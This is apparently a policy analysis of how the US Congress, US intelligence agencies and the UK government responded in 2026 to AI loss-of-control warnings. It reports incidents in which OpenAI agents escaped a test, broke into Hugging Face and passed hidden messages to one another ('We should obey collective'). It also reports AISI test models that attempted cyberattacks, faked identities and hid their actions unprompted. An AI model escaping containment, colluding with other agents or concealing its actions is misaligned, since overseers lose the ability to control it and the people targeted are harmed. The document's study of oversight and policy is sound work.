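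These break-ins met only some of Birkland's conditions. They were sudden and suggested that worse could happen. But the known victims were mostly technology organisations, with no large group of voters behind them, and the public learned the details in pieces. As late as September, six research groups said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites to pass messages, as Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The slow disclosure may also have helped, because it kept the subject in the news for two months.

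In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity, and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed.

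*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Coxon's post seems to have drawn more members into the argument in three days than the Hugging Face break-in had in seven weeks. Perhaps members found extinction more alarming than a hacked company, or were impressed that an insider had given up money to talk about it. Timing also helped Coxon, who resigned just before members returned from the summer recess, while OpenAI's disclosure came shortly before the recess began.

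Company heads followed on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. By Kingdon's account, their support for a slowdown should have mattered a good deal, because industry opposition often stops a proposal from advancing.

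Bernie Sanders then invited senators to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). No AI company was due to speak. The briefing differed from those ControlAI had been giving because Cotra could describe what AI agents had actually done, so senators didn't have to rely only on famous scientists' opinions.

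Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked on 14 September for a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier AI, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The last two are familiar concerns about rival states and misuse. Democrats were keener on regulation than Republicans, and alarm about AI was higher that week than at any other time in the year, but their leader still asked mostly about threats that the intelligence agencies already knew how to assess.

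Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo presented the full loss-of-control claim on 30 September to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Republican Josh Hawley. Kokotajlo said OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by having AI systems do all their research, and he put the chance of that research automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said people would then resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was going on.

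In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) recommended far more openness, because OpenAI had let outside investigators look into only one of several incidents and had given them six days on its premises. He also recommended cutting the share of computing power that the companies spend on AI research and development from around half, by his estimate, to something like 10%.

### Which proposals were ready beforehand

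Several of the best-known bills were under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped 13 July. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents it as a response to the break-in. Moran had already introduced a bill in late June on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

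The FRONTIER Act, which appeared on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, also began earlier, as a 269-page discussion draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a federal override of state AI laws. According to LawAI, which analyses AI law, Trahan wrote that she was moved to support a bill by the announcement of Mythos, the Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. She is one of the few members who have said what changed their minds. The evidence she cited was about a model that already existed, and it supported the misuse claim.

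All this fits Kingdon's theory. The break-in gave members a reason to introduce proposals that they or their colleagues had already drafted, so it can explain the timing of those bills much better than their content.

The Kill Switch Act shows the drawback of applying a ready-made proposal to a new problem. It would require the largest AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But it might not apply to a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill counts only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI hadn't released the model involved. The government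 could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs, but a company would still have a decent case that it didn't have to report the incident.

The bill defines loss of control very broadly, as a case in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could include a coding assistant that cheats on a task but stops as soon as it is told to. The bill could therefore cover trivial misbehaviour by a product on sale but miss a serious escape from a laboratory, where the people most worried about superintelligence expect the danger to start.

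Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act owes more to the incidents. The 3 September announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the break-ins and quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another, including "We should obey collective". Like the British bill, the ban also covers systems with certain precursor abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons among these abilities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds getting into secured systems without authorisation. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July could do that, so the ban could outlaw some existing systems.

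### The bills in December

By 4 December, three more detailed bills on frontier AI were in circulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Stage in early December 2026 |
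| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new Department of AI has set rules | Introduced in September, no vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require a working shutdown ability, and let Homeland Security order its use | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
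| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat), with Obernolte (Republican) on the original only | Require incident reports and independent audits, and allow emergency orders | Introduced in July, since revised by Trahan |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding standards and limit the pace of development | Discussion draft |
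| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Just introduced |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (Republican) | Require developers to report incidents | Introduced in June |
| Select or joint committee on AI | Ruben Gallego and Chris Van Hollen (Democrats) | Give AI a committee of its own | No decision by party leaders |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the loss-of-control claim. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, set limits on how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. CAISI is also the body with a budget of about $10 million a year, and it could hardly place evaluators in every leading company for that. (Senator Mark Warner gave the same name to a different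 proposal in July, which would have CAISI's parent agency lead a process for testing and verifying models.)

A bigger weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If Congress moved as fast as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would pass the bill around December 2027, and the main rules would start in mid-2029. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. He could easily be wrong about the date, but a legislator who believes him should care a great deal about the 18-month delay.

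### Why no binding law has followed

**Fear of losing to China.** House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress hurried to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Nine days later, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins the race in superintelligence wins, using "superintelligence" as his new name for AI in general. Lifland and colleagues counter that slowing American companies would slow China as well, since Chinese companies copy and steal from American models and would have less to take. This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't show that America would keep its lead, because America could slow down more than China and let it catch up.

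A separate scandal shows that Congress moves much faster against a rival state than on loss of control. In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset. The customer had already been accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Lau and colleagues report that within about a month, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Members had several chip bills ready, the defence bill had to pass, and nobody in either party's leadership wanted to defend selling chips to China's military suppliers. Kingdon's three conditions were all in place for chip restrictions, but not for loss of control.

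Committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Johnson, who largely controls what the House votes on, preferred to have members meet with AI executives. That month, ten House members from both parties cited the escapes in asking the leadership to speed up AI bills (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The House then had only a few working days left before members went home to campaign. President Trump prefers voluntary measures and could veto any bill Congress passed.

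Both parties are also divided. Among Republicans, Luna's special session contrasts with Johnson's warning against panic, and Moran, who sponsors two of the bills, says "we need AI to flourish". On the Democratic side, Sanders wants a ban while others want testing and reports. Three Democrats supported the June discussion draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Even groups that campaign on the danger disagree. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wouldn't endorse their ban.

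AI companies would much rather follow one federal rule than fifty state ones, so overriding state laws is the main concession supporters of regulation can offer in return for federal rules. The June draft offered a three-year override (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from adding certain new duties. After the November election, Trahan proposed keeping any state law that protects people better than the federal one, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to her new version. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

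The same dispute held up oil-spill legislation. For people who want strict rules, the change clearly improves the bills, but it also removes a reason for Republicans to vote for them. California is considering its own emergency shutdown power and a cap on the computing power that companies devote to automated AI research. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state may act before Congress. If it does, companies might start asking Congress for a federal law, and members would again have something to bargain with.

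No committee in Congress is clearly responsible for the subject either. The Kill Switch Act went to House Homeland Security, and an AI whistleblower bill went to Education and the Workforce. Obernolte and Trahan sit on Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology legislation. Kokotajlo gave his warning about superintelligence to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. A select committee would help, and Solender's sources thought in September that it had wide support. But some members worried even then that it would take work from existing committees, and incoming chairs were lobbying against it after the election. In the Senate, Van Hollen backed a joint committee and then lost the contest for party leader to Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports one.

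### What the election and the companies changed

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, so they will decide which bills get hearings and votes and will be able to subpoena companies. Lieu, who will have the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, wanted a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Every bill that hasn't passed by then will expire and would have to be reintroduced. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response.

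The Democratic majority is too small to make law without Trump. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to vote with all the Democrats. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks this is achievable, and names Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led the push for action. To override a veto, Democrats would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many Republican votes, and suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, such as protection for whistleblowers and rules against the theft of AI models, or attaching provisions to bills that have to pass.

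A compromise with the White House might avoid a veto but leave loss of control unaddressed. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats could look for common ground with the AI legislation framework that the White House published in March. He described the framework as covering children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and teaching people to use AI.

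On 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and slower progress at the frontier in general. The government could block models it judged unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

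Amodei's list resembles the SAFE AI Act, but the bill didn't come from him. Its sponsors had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Amodei's essay makes it harder to claim that evaluators and speed limits would destroy the industry, because members who support them can now point out that the head of a leading AI company wants them too. He also backs three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times. A package that slowed American companies and held China back at the same time would at least address Johnson's objection, and it is probably the most promising way to get Republican votes.

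One reason for caution is that Trump has backed some of these ideas, but mostly as voluntary measures. In September he signed a voluntary accord with six company heads that includes internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. Amodei's second essay gives Trump no obvious reason to accept a law that would bind the companies. Another reason for caution is that some members of Congress don't trust companies to write the rules for their own business. Casar replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." In September, Kokotajlo suggested judging the sincerity of such proposals by whether progress toward automated AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic slows. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks,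 which is some evidence of sincerity but not conclusive.

### Did earlier briefings matter?

There is no known evidence that members of Congress whom campaigners had briefed acted sooner than the rest. ControlAI's published totals don't identify the members it had met by the spring, so outsiders can't check how many later sponsored a bill. ControlAI, the AI Policy Network and three other groups supported the Kill Switch Act on the day it appeared, so they were in touch with Lieu's office or at least quick to respond. But they may not have persuaded Lieu, who had talked about the dangers of AI for years.

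Prior interest seems to have mattered. Lieu, Beyer and Sanders were all on record about AGI by 2025, and each sponsored one of the main bills of 2026. The incidents mostly prompted members like them, who already had a position, to act on it. This isn't evidence that briefings work, since such members are also the most likely to accept one. The best members to study for an effect of briefings would be those such as Maloy and Luna, if they were new to the subject. This would require finding out whom they had met before July and comparing them with similar members who had had no such meetings.

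Advocates may have made more difference by being prepared. Kingdon and Birkland would both expect this, since an event helps those who already have a proposal and allies. Groups that had spent a year or more in Washington were ready to endorse a bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. But if preparation mainly helps members who already want to act, we can learn little from it about whether a briefing can win over the others.

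One senior Democrat's reaction suggests that such warnings can also fail. The top Democrat on a House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, had heard warnings like Coxon's before and thought Coxon was wrong. The lawmaker said that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because its staff could learn about the subject and the lawmaker's own staff wouldn't have to.

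## What would move intelligence agencies and militaries?

American and British intelligence agencies took AI much more seriously in 2026, mostly because it makes hackers, terrorists and rival states more dangerous. They said far less about losing control of AI. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised that danger with MPs in November, his main source was AISI, a testing body staffed by scientists. The agencies would need better evidence to rank loss of control much higher. Most of that evidence is inside private companies, so legislators may have to get it for the agencies.

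### How an agency takes up a threat

Intelligence agencies mostly study what their political leaders ask about. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence turns the president's priorities into a ranked list of subjects, which guides how the agencies divide their satellites, intercepts, informants and staff. Collectors gather information on those subjects, and analysts judge what it means. The analysts' conclusions go into threat assessments, which leaders use when they set budgets and the next round of priorities.

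A new subject can stay a low priority because collectors gather little about it, analysts then have little to report, and leaders see no reason to move it up.

The published standards for American intelligence agencies also tie analysts' words to probabilities, so "likely" means a 55–80% chance and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Analysts state separately how confident they are, which depends on the quality of their sources. They might call an event likely with low confidence, for example, if they have only a few reports. An analyst could put a probability on losing control of a superintelligence, but only with low confidence, and leaders have good reason to hesitate before spending much on a low-confidence judgement.

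Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, gave senators a typical intelligence judgement in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026). She said that Iran had space-launch technology it could use to begin developing a usable intercontinental missile before 2035, should Tehran attempt it. Her statement includes an actor, an ability, a date and a condition about intent. A comparable statement about superintelligence would have to omit most of these.

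Even a threat that intelligence agencies list may get little attention. In January 2019, the American agencies warned that the country remained vulnerable to a large pandemic, and it was still badly prepared when Covid-19 arrived a year later. In December 1998, the CIA's director, George Tenet, wrote in a memo that the agency was at war with Osama bin Laden's network and that he wanted no resources spared. The 9/11 Commission later found that the memo had little effect.

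The attacks of 11 September 2001 had a much larger effect. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), the commission's findings led to sweeping reforms, including the creation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. Those reforms came only after 2,977 people had died, and a disaster caused by superintelligence might leave nobody able to make reforms afterward.

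### Why loss of control fits badly

Agencies sort threats by who is behind them. The House Intelligence Committee lists terrorists, adversary nations, malign cyber actors and criminal organisations as the sources of danger agencies must detect. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly said that his staff had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in a year, about 75% of them probably linked to states (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). An AI system that broke into a water company without anyone telling it to would not fit these categories well. Analysts might attribute the attack to an unknown group and spend months searching for that group.

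American law also limits what intelligence agencies can learn about American AI companies. Executive Order 12333, the main set of rules for American intelligence, defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and people, or international terrorists. It treats a company incorporated in the United States much like an American citizen, so the CIA can't freely spy on OpenAI to find out whether its models are becoming hard to control. The FBI can investigate at home, but it needs grounds such as a suspected crime or a foreign agent, and building a dangerous AI system is not in itself a federal crime. Agencies can still use public information and whatever companies choose to give them.

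The rules make it much easier to protect an AI company than to examine one. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Several agencies already have people and legal powers to deal with a Chinese spy in a laboratory, because foreign espionage is a familiar problem. Nobody has an equivalent job for dealing with problems caused by the laboratory's own model.

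The agencies depend on companies for evidence even of misuse. Gabbard's main example of AI in cyberattacks was an extortion operation in August 2025 against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Her description closely matches a case that Anthropic made public that month, in which a criminal used its Claude model to break into at least 17 organisations. If it was the same case, the agencies' main example came from a company that had examined its customers' activity and chose to disclose what it found. A company that found its model evading the company's controls would have more reason to keep quiet.

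Britain's legal position is a little better. MI5 works domestically, and the Security Service Act 1989 makes it responsible for protecting national security in general. The act names espionage, terrorism and sabotage but doesn't limit MI5 to them, so MI5 could probably study loss of control without a new law. But while Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic are American. By long custom Britain and the United States don't spy on each other, so British officials have to ask for information about those companies.

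### AI and nuclear weapons in the American assessment

The US government's latest public ranking of threats is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on 18 March 2026. It gives AI its own heading and about a page of text. Weapons of mass destruction get about two pages, and missiles come up again under homeland defence. Gabbard summarised the assessment for the Senate Intelligence Committee the same day, and she described AI and weapons of mass destruction differently, which is more revealing than the page counts.

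| | Nuclear weapons and missiles | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is behind the threat | Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan | China, as "the most capable competitor", and unnamed cyber actors |
| Size of the threat | More than 3,000 missiles able to reach the US, rising to more than 16,000 by 2035 | No figure |
| What might happen | A strike on the US, or a war such as the one in Ukraine escalating to nuclear use | Faster cyberattacks, help in designing weapons, and risks from AI on the battlefield |
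| What it says about control | Russia could lose control of events in an "escalatory spiral" | Humans must "remain in control" of AI |

The missile figures overstate the growth in nuclear weapons because they include weapons with conventional warheads, but figures like these still get programmes funded.

Gabbard did mention something close to loss of control when she said it would be critical for humans to stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is a striking phrase for an intelligence chief, and campaigners could fairly quote it as evidence that the agencies know of the claim. But she didn't introduce it with "the IC assesses", the phrase that marks a formal judgement by the intelligence community and begins nearly all her statements about missiles. She also gave no probability, date or example. Her statement reads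 more like advice than a finding, and she moved on to weapons design two sentences later.

ODNI focuses on threats during the next year, and few people expect superintelligence that soon. This is at most part of the explanation, since the missile forecast runs nine years ahead. ODNI also includes subjects where early attention might head off a greater threat later, and campaigners say the same of superintelligence.

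US intelligence agencies generally treat AI as a force that shapes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists, and hardly as a threat in its own right, though their 2026 threat assessment gave it a much larger place than those of 2024 or 2025 (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) likewise reads the assessment as mainly about technology as a source of national power. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about cyber threats in June 2026.

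It is reasonable to see AI as an amplifier of existing threats, since criminals and states are using it and agencies can act against them. But this view leaves out attacks that AI agents carry out without an order from any hacker or government, as happened at Hugging Face in July. An analyst who thinks of AI only as a tool would have no obvious category for such an attack.

Evidence is also only part of what determines the list. Defense One points out that the 2026 assessment barely mentions AI-made disinformation or election interference, which agency heads had discussed at length in 2024. The technology for faking videos had not got worse, but over those two years the Republican party and then the Trump administration had dismantled efforts to stop misinformation from spreading, and analysts were presumably aware of this. The foreword, quoted in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang,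 2026), warns against thinking that every problem is "of equal importance to the U.S." That is sensible advice, but the president chooses the people who decide which problems matter less. Better evidence about loss of control might have little effect on the published ranking while he considers the subject a hoax.

### How Britain got there

Britain is the better place to study what moves a government to act, because its AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes enough about its tests to compare them with what ministers did next.

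AISI's remit included the risk of AI undermining human control early on. In February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said its scientists were studying this risk along with weapons and cyberattacks (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In two sentences of a letter that year, he told Parliament that ministers had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, but little followed from this.

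The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes tests of whether models have the skills a dangerous system would need first, and whether they can do simplified versions of AI research and of copying themselves to other computers. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI saw early signs of these abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model did anything harmful of its own accord. These results gave ministers at the time no strong reason to call loss of control a present danger.

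The first big change was in hacking. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview and reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to business leaders that AI models could now do work that had needed rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the letter to the Mythos results. So ministers acted within days of a test result, but both the test and the letter were about misuse.

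Eastern Eye reports that over the summer, models in AISI's tests attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing, all without instructions to do so. AISI could no longer say, as it could in December, that it had seen no such behaviour. The change may partly reflect harder tests and models with more tools, and the behaviour occurred in a laboratory.

Parliament had trouble finding out what AISI knew. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite until that week. In another letter, published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee asked ministers whether AI companies had to report incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The government's written statement on AI, HCWS314, also came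 out on 7 September, after the break-in and AISI's summer tests, but it listed no bill on frontier AI.

Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about this in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI "poses risks to our national security" but could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He didn't say which risks he meant.

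### MI5's new centre

On 13 October Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. It will sit inside MI5 and draw on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and threats from states.

McCallum's evidence was mostly about misuse. He said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. His greatest worry was that AI might help somebody make a biological weapon, which he said had not happened. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that she thought states and well-resourced groups were the more immediate concern, since AI mainly helps people who already have expertise.

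But McCallum also said that people had no historical experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". Calling the AI an "actor" makes it the adversary, which solves, at least verbally, the problem of a threat with nobody behind it. Agencies that think in terms of actors can then ask what the AI is able to do, how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching, and what would stop it, though they have little hope yet of learning what it wants.

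McCallum says the centre's purpose is to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give government "a single version of the truth". This should help if departments are receiving contradictory advice, but it also risks hiding uncertainty. Robin Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that the government's published case had left out important warnings about how limited that intelligence was. The centre would need to include experts' disagreements in its advice, because they disagree so much on this subject.

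AISI's seat in the centre is probably the most important detail for loss of control, because it gives laboratory results a regular way into a formal threat assessment. It isn't yet known whether MI5's analysts will use it for more than cyberattacks and bioweapons.

### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's warning about loss of control reached Burnham more directly. Over the last weekend of November, de Zoete and AISI's director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to him, and he asked them to publish the letter. Self (2026) quotes it at some length in *Burnham*. They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said they had "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

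ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. These are good measurements of how quickly AI is getting better at hacking, but they provide little direct evidence about whether people are losing the ability to oversee it. AISI is relying on its own judgement when it infers the second from the first.

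AISI was candid about its uncertainty. The central claim in its letter begins "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", and Burnham kept those words when he read it aloud to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. An intelligence analyst would still find the claim hard to use, because "could" has no agreed probability. British analysts, by contrast, use "realistic possibility" to mean a roughly 40–50% chance. AISI may not have been able to give a number honestly, but a range with reasons would help ministers compare this danger with others.

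Burnham's evidence mixed two threats. He told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier suggested the use of AI, and that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* notes that the NCSC had already told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and that the Bank of England had just warned about frontier models.

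Most of his firm commitments were about the attack. He ordered an investigation and a quick review of cyber defences in every department, and the government promised an amendment under which it would review whether the new cyber security rules should cover its own services. On loss of control, he offered diplomacy and a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He wants the G20 countries to agree in November 2027 on a "Manchester compact", under which people would always be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act.

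| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence shortly before it | Threat it mainly addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 April | Ministers' letter to business leaders | AISI's test of Mythos | Misuse |
| 13 October | MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre | Terrorists caught trying to use AI, faster cyberattacks | Misuse, with a remark about AI as an actor |
| 30 November | Review of departments' cyber defences | The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions | Misuse |
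| 30 November | G20 plan and Cabinet committee | AISI's letter | Loss of control |

The order of events doesn't prove that the evidence caused the steps. MI5 had presumably been planning its centre for months, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that same weekend. He also told MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, had raised everyone's understanding "far beyond where it was just a few months ago". This fits the experiments in which an insider's briefings did more than an outside advocate's, although one prime minister's gracious remark is weak evidence.

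A Cabinet committee matters in Whitehall because its decisions bind the whole government. If the prime minister chairs it, departments and agencies will want to have something to report at its meetings. That is how a subject gets a higher priority and more people to collect information about it.

### Washington's answer

Trump's executive order of June 2026 brought American agencies into the testing of AI models. The classified tests, including the National Security Agency's secret benchmark, mainly measure how well models can hack. The results should also help in assessing the risk of loss of control, since a model would need to be good at hacking to escape. But a benchmark of ability doesn't show whether a model would hack without being ordered to, and that behavior would be new to the agencies.

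In October Trump put Jay Clayton, who had been Director of National Intelligence for two months, in charge of AI policy as head of the new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with experience in cybersecurity, not an AI researcher (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). The job takes him well outside intelligence, into domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

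The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Its members include the vice president, the defence secretary and several other senior officials. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies among those the force will consult. No findings are known to have come out by early December.

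The task force's known instructions suggest that loss of control won't be central to its work. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", a direct statement of the rival-state claim. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the task force will leave most risk management to the industry and will recommend improvements to the government's response only under existing powers. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* adds that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and also a member, had called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist.

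Under its charter, as RBC-Ukraine reports it, the force is to review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks of AI systems, which could still prove valuable. If it did this well, it would find that the government often learns about them from the companies or the press. The charter also mentions planning for threats from building AI into society's systems. This is at least related to passive loss of control, where people gradually hand over important decisions to AI.

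Clayton's two jobs are in tension. As intelligence chief, he is supposed to give the president objective assessments, independent of politics, and his office will write the next annual threat assessment. As head of the force, he is responsible for keeping America ahead. If his analysts concluded that the race itself was dangerous, he would have to present a finding that undercut his other job. But nobody is better placed to make the subject a higher priority, and if he came to believe in the danger, the agencies would hear about it quickly.

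### What the Pentagon has been told to do

Militaries see AI first as a capability they want. Gabbard told senators that it had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent wars, and no general wants to be slower than the enemy. The Pentagon does have a directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, which requires designers to reduce the chance of failures that lead to unintended attacks and requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But it treats loss of control as a weapon fault for engineers and testers to fix, rather than a threat for planners to prepare for.

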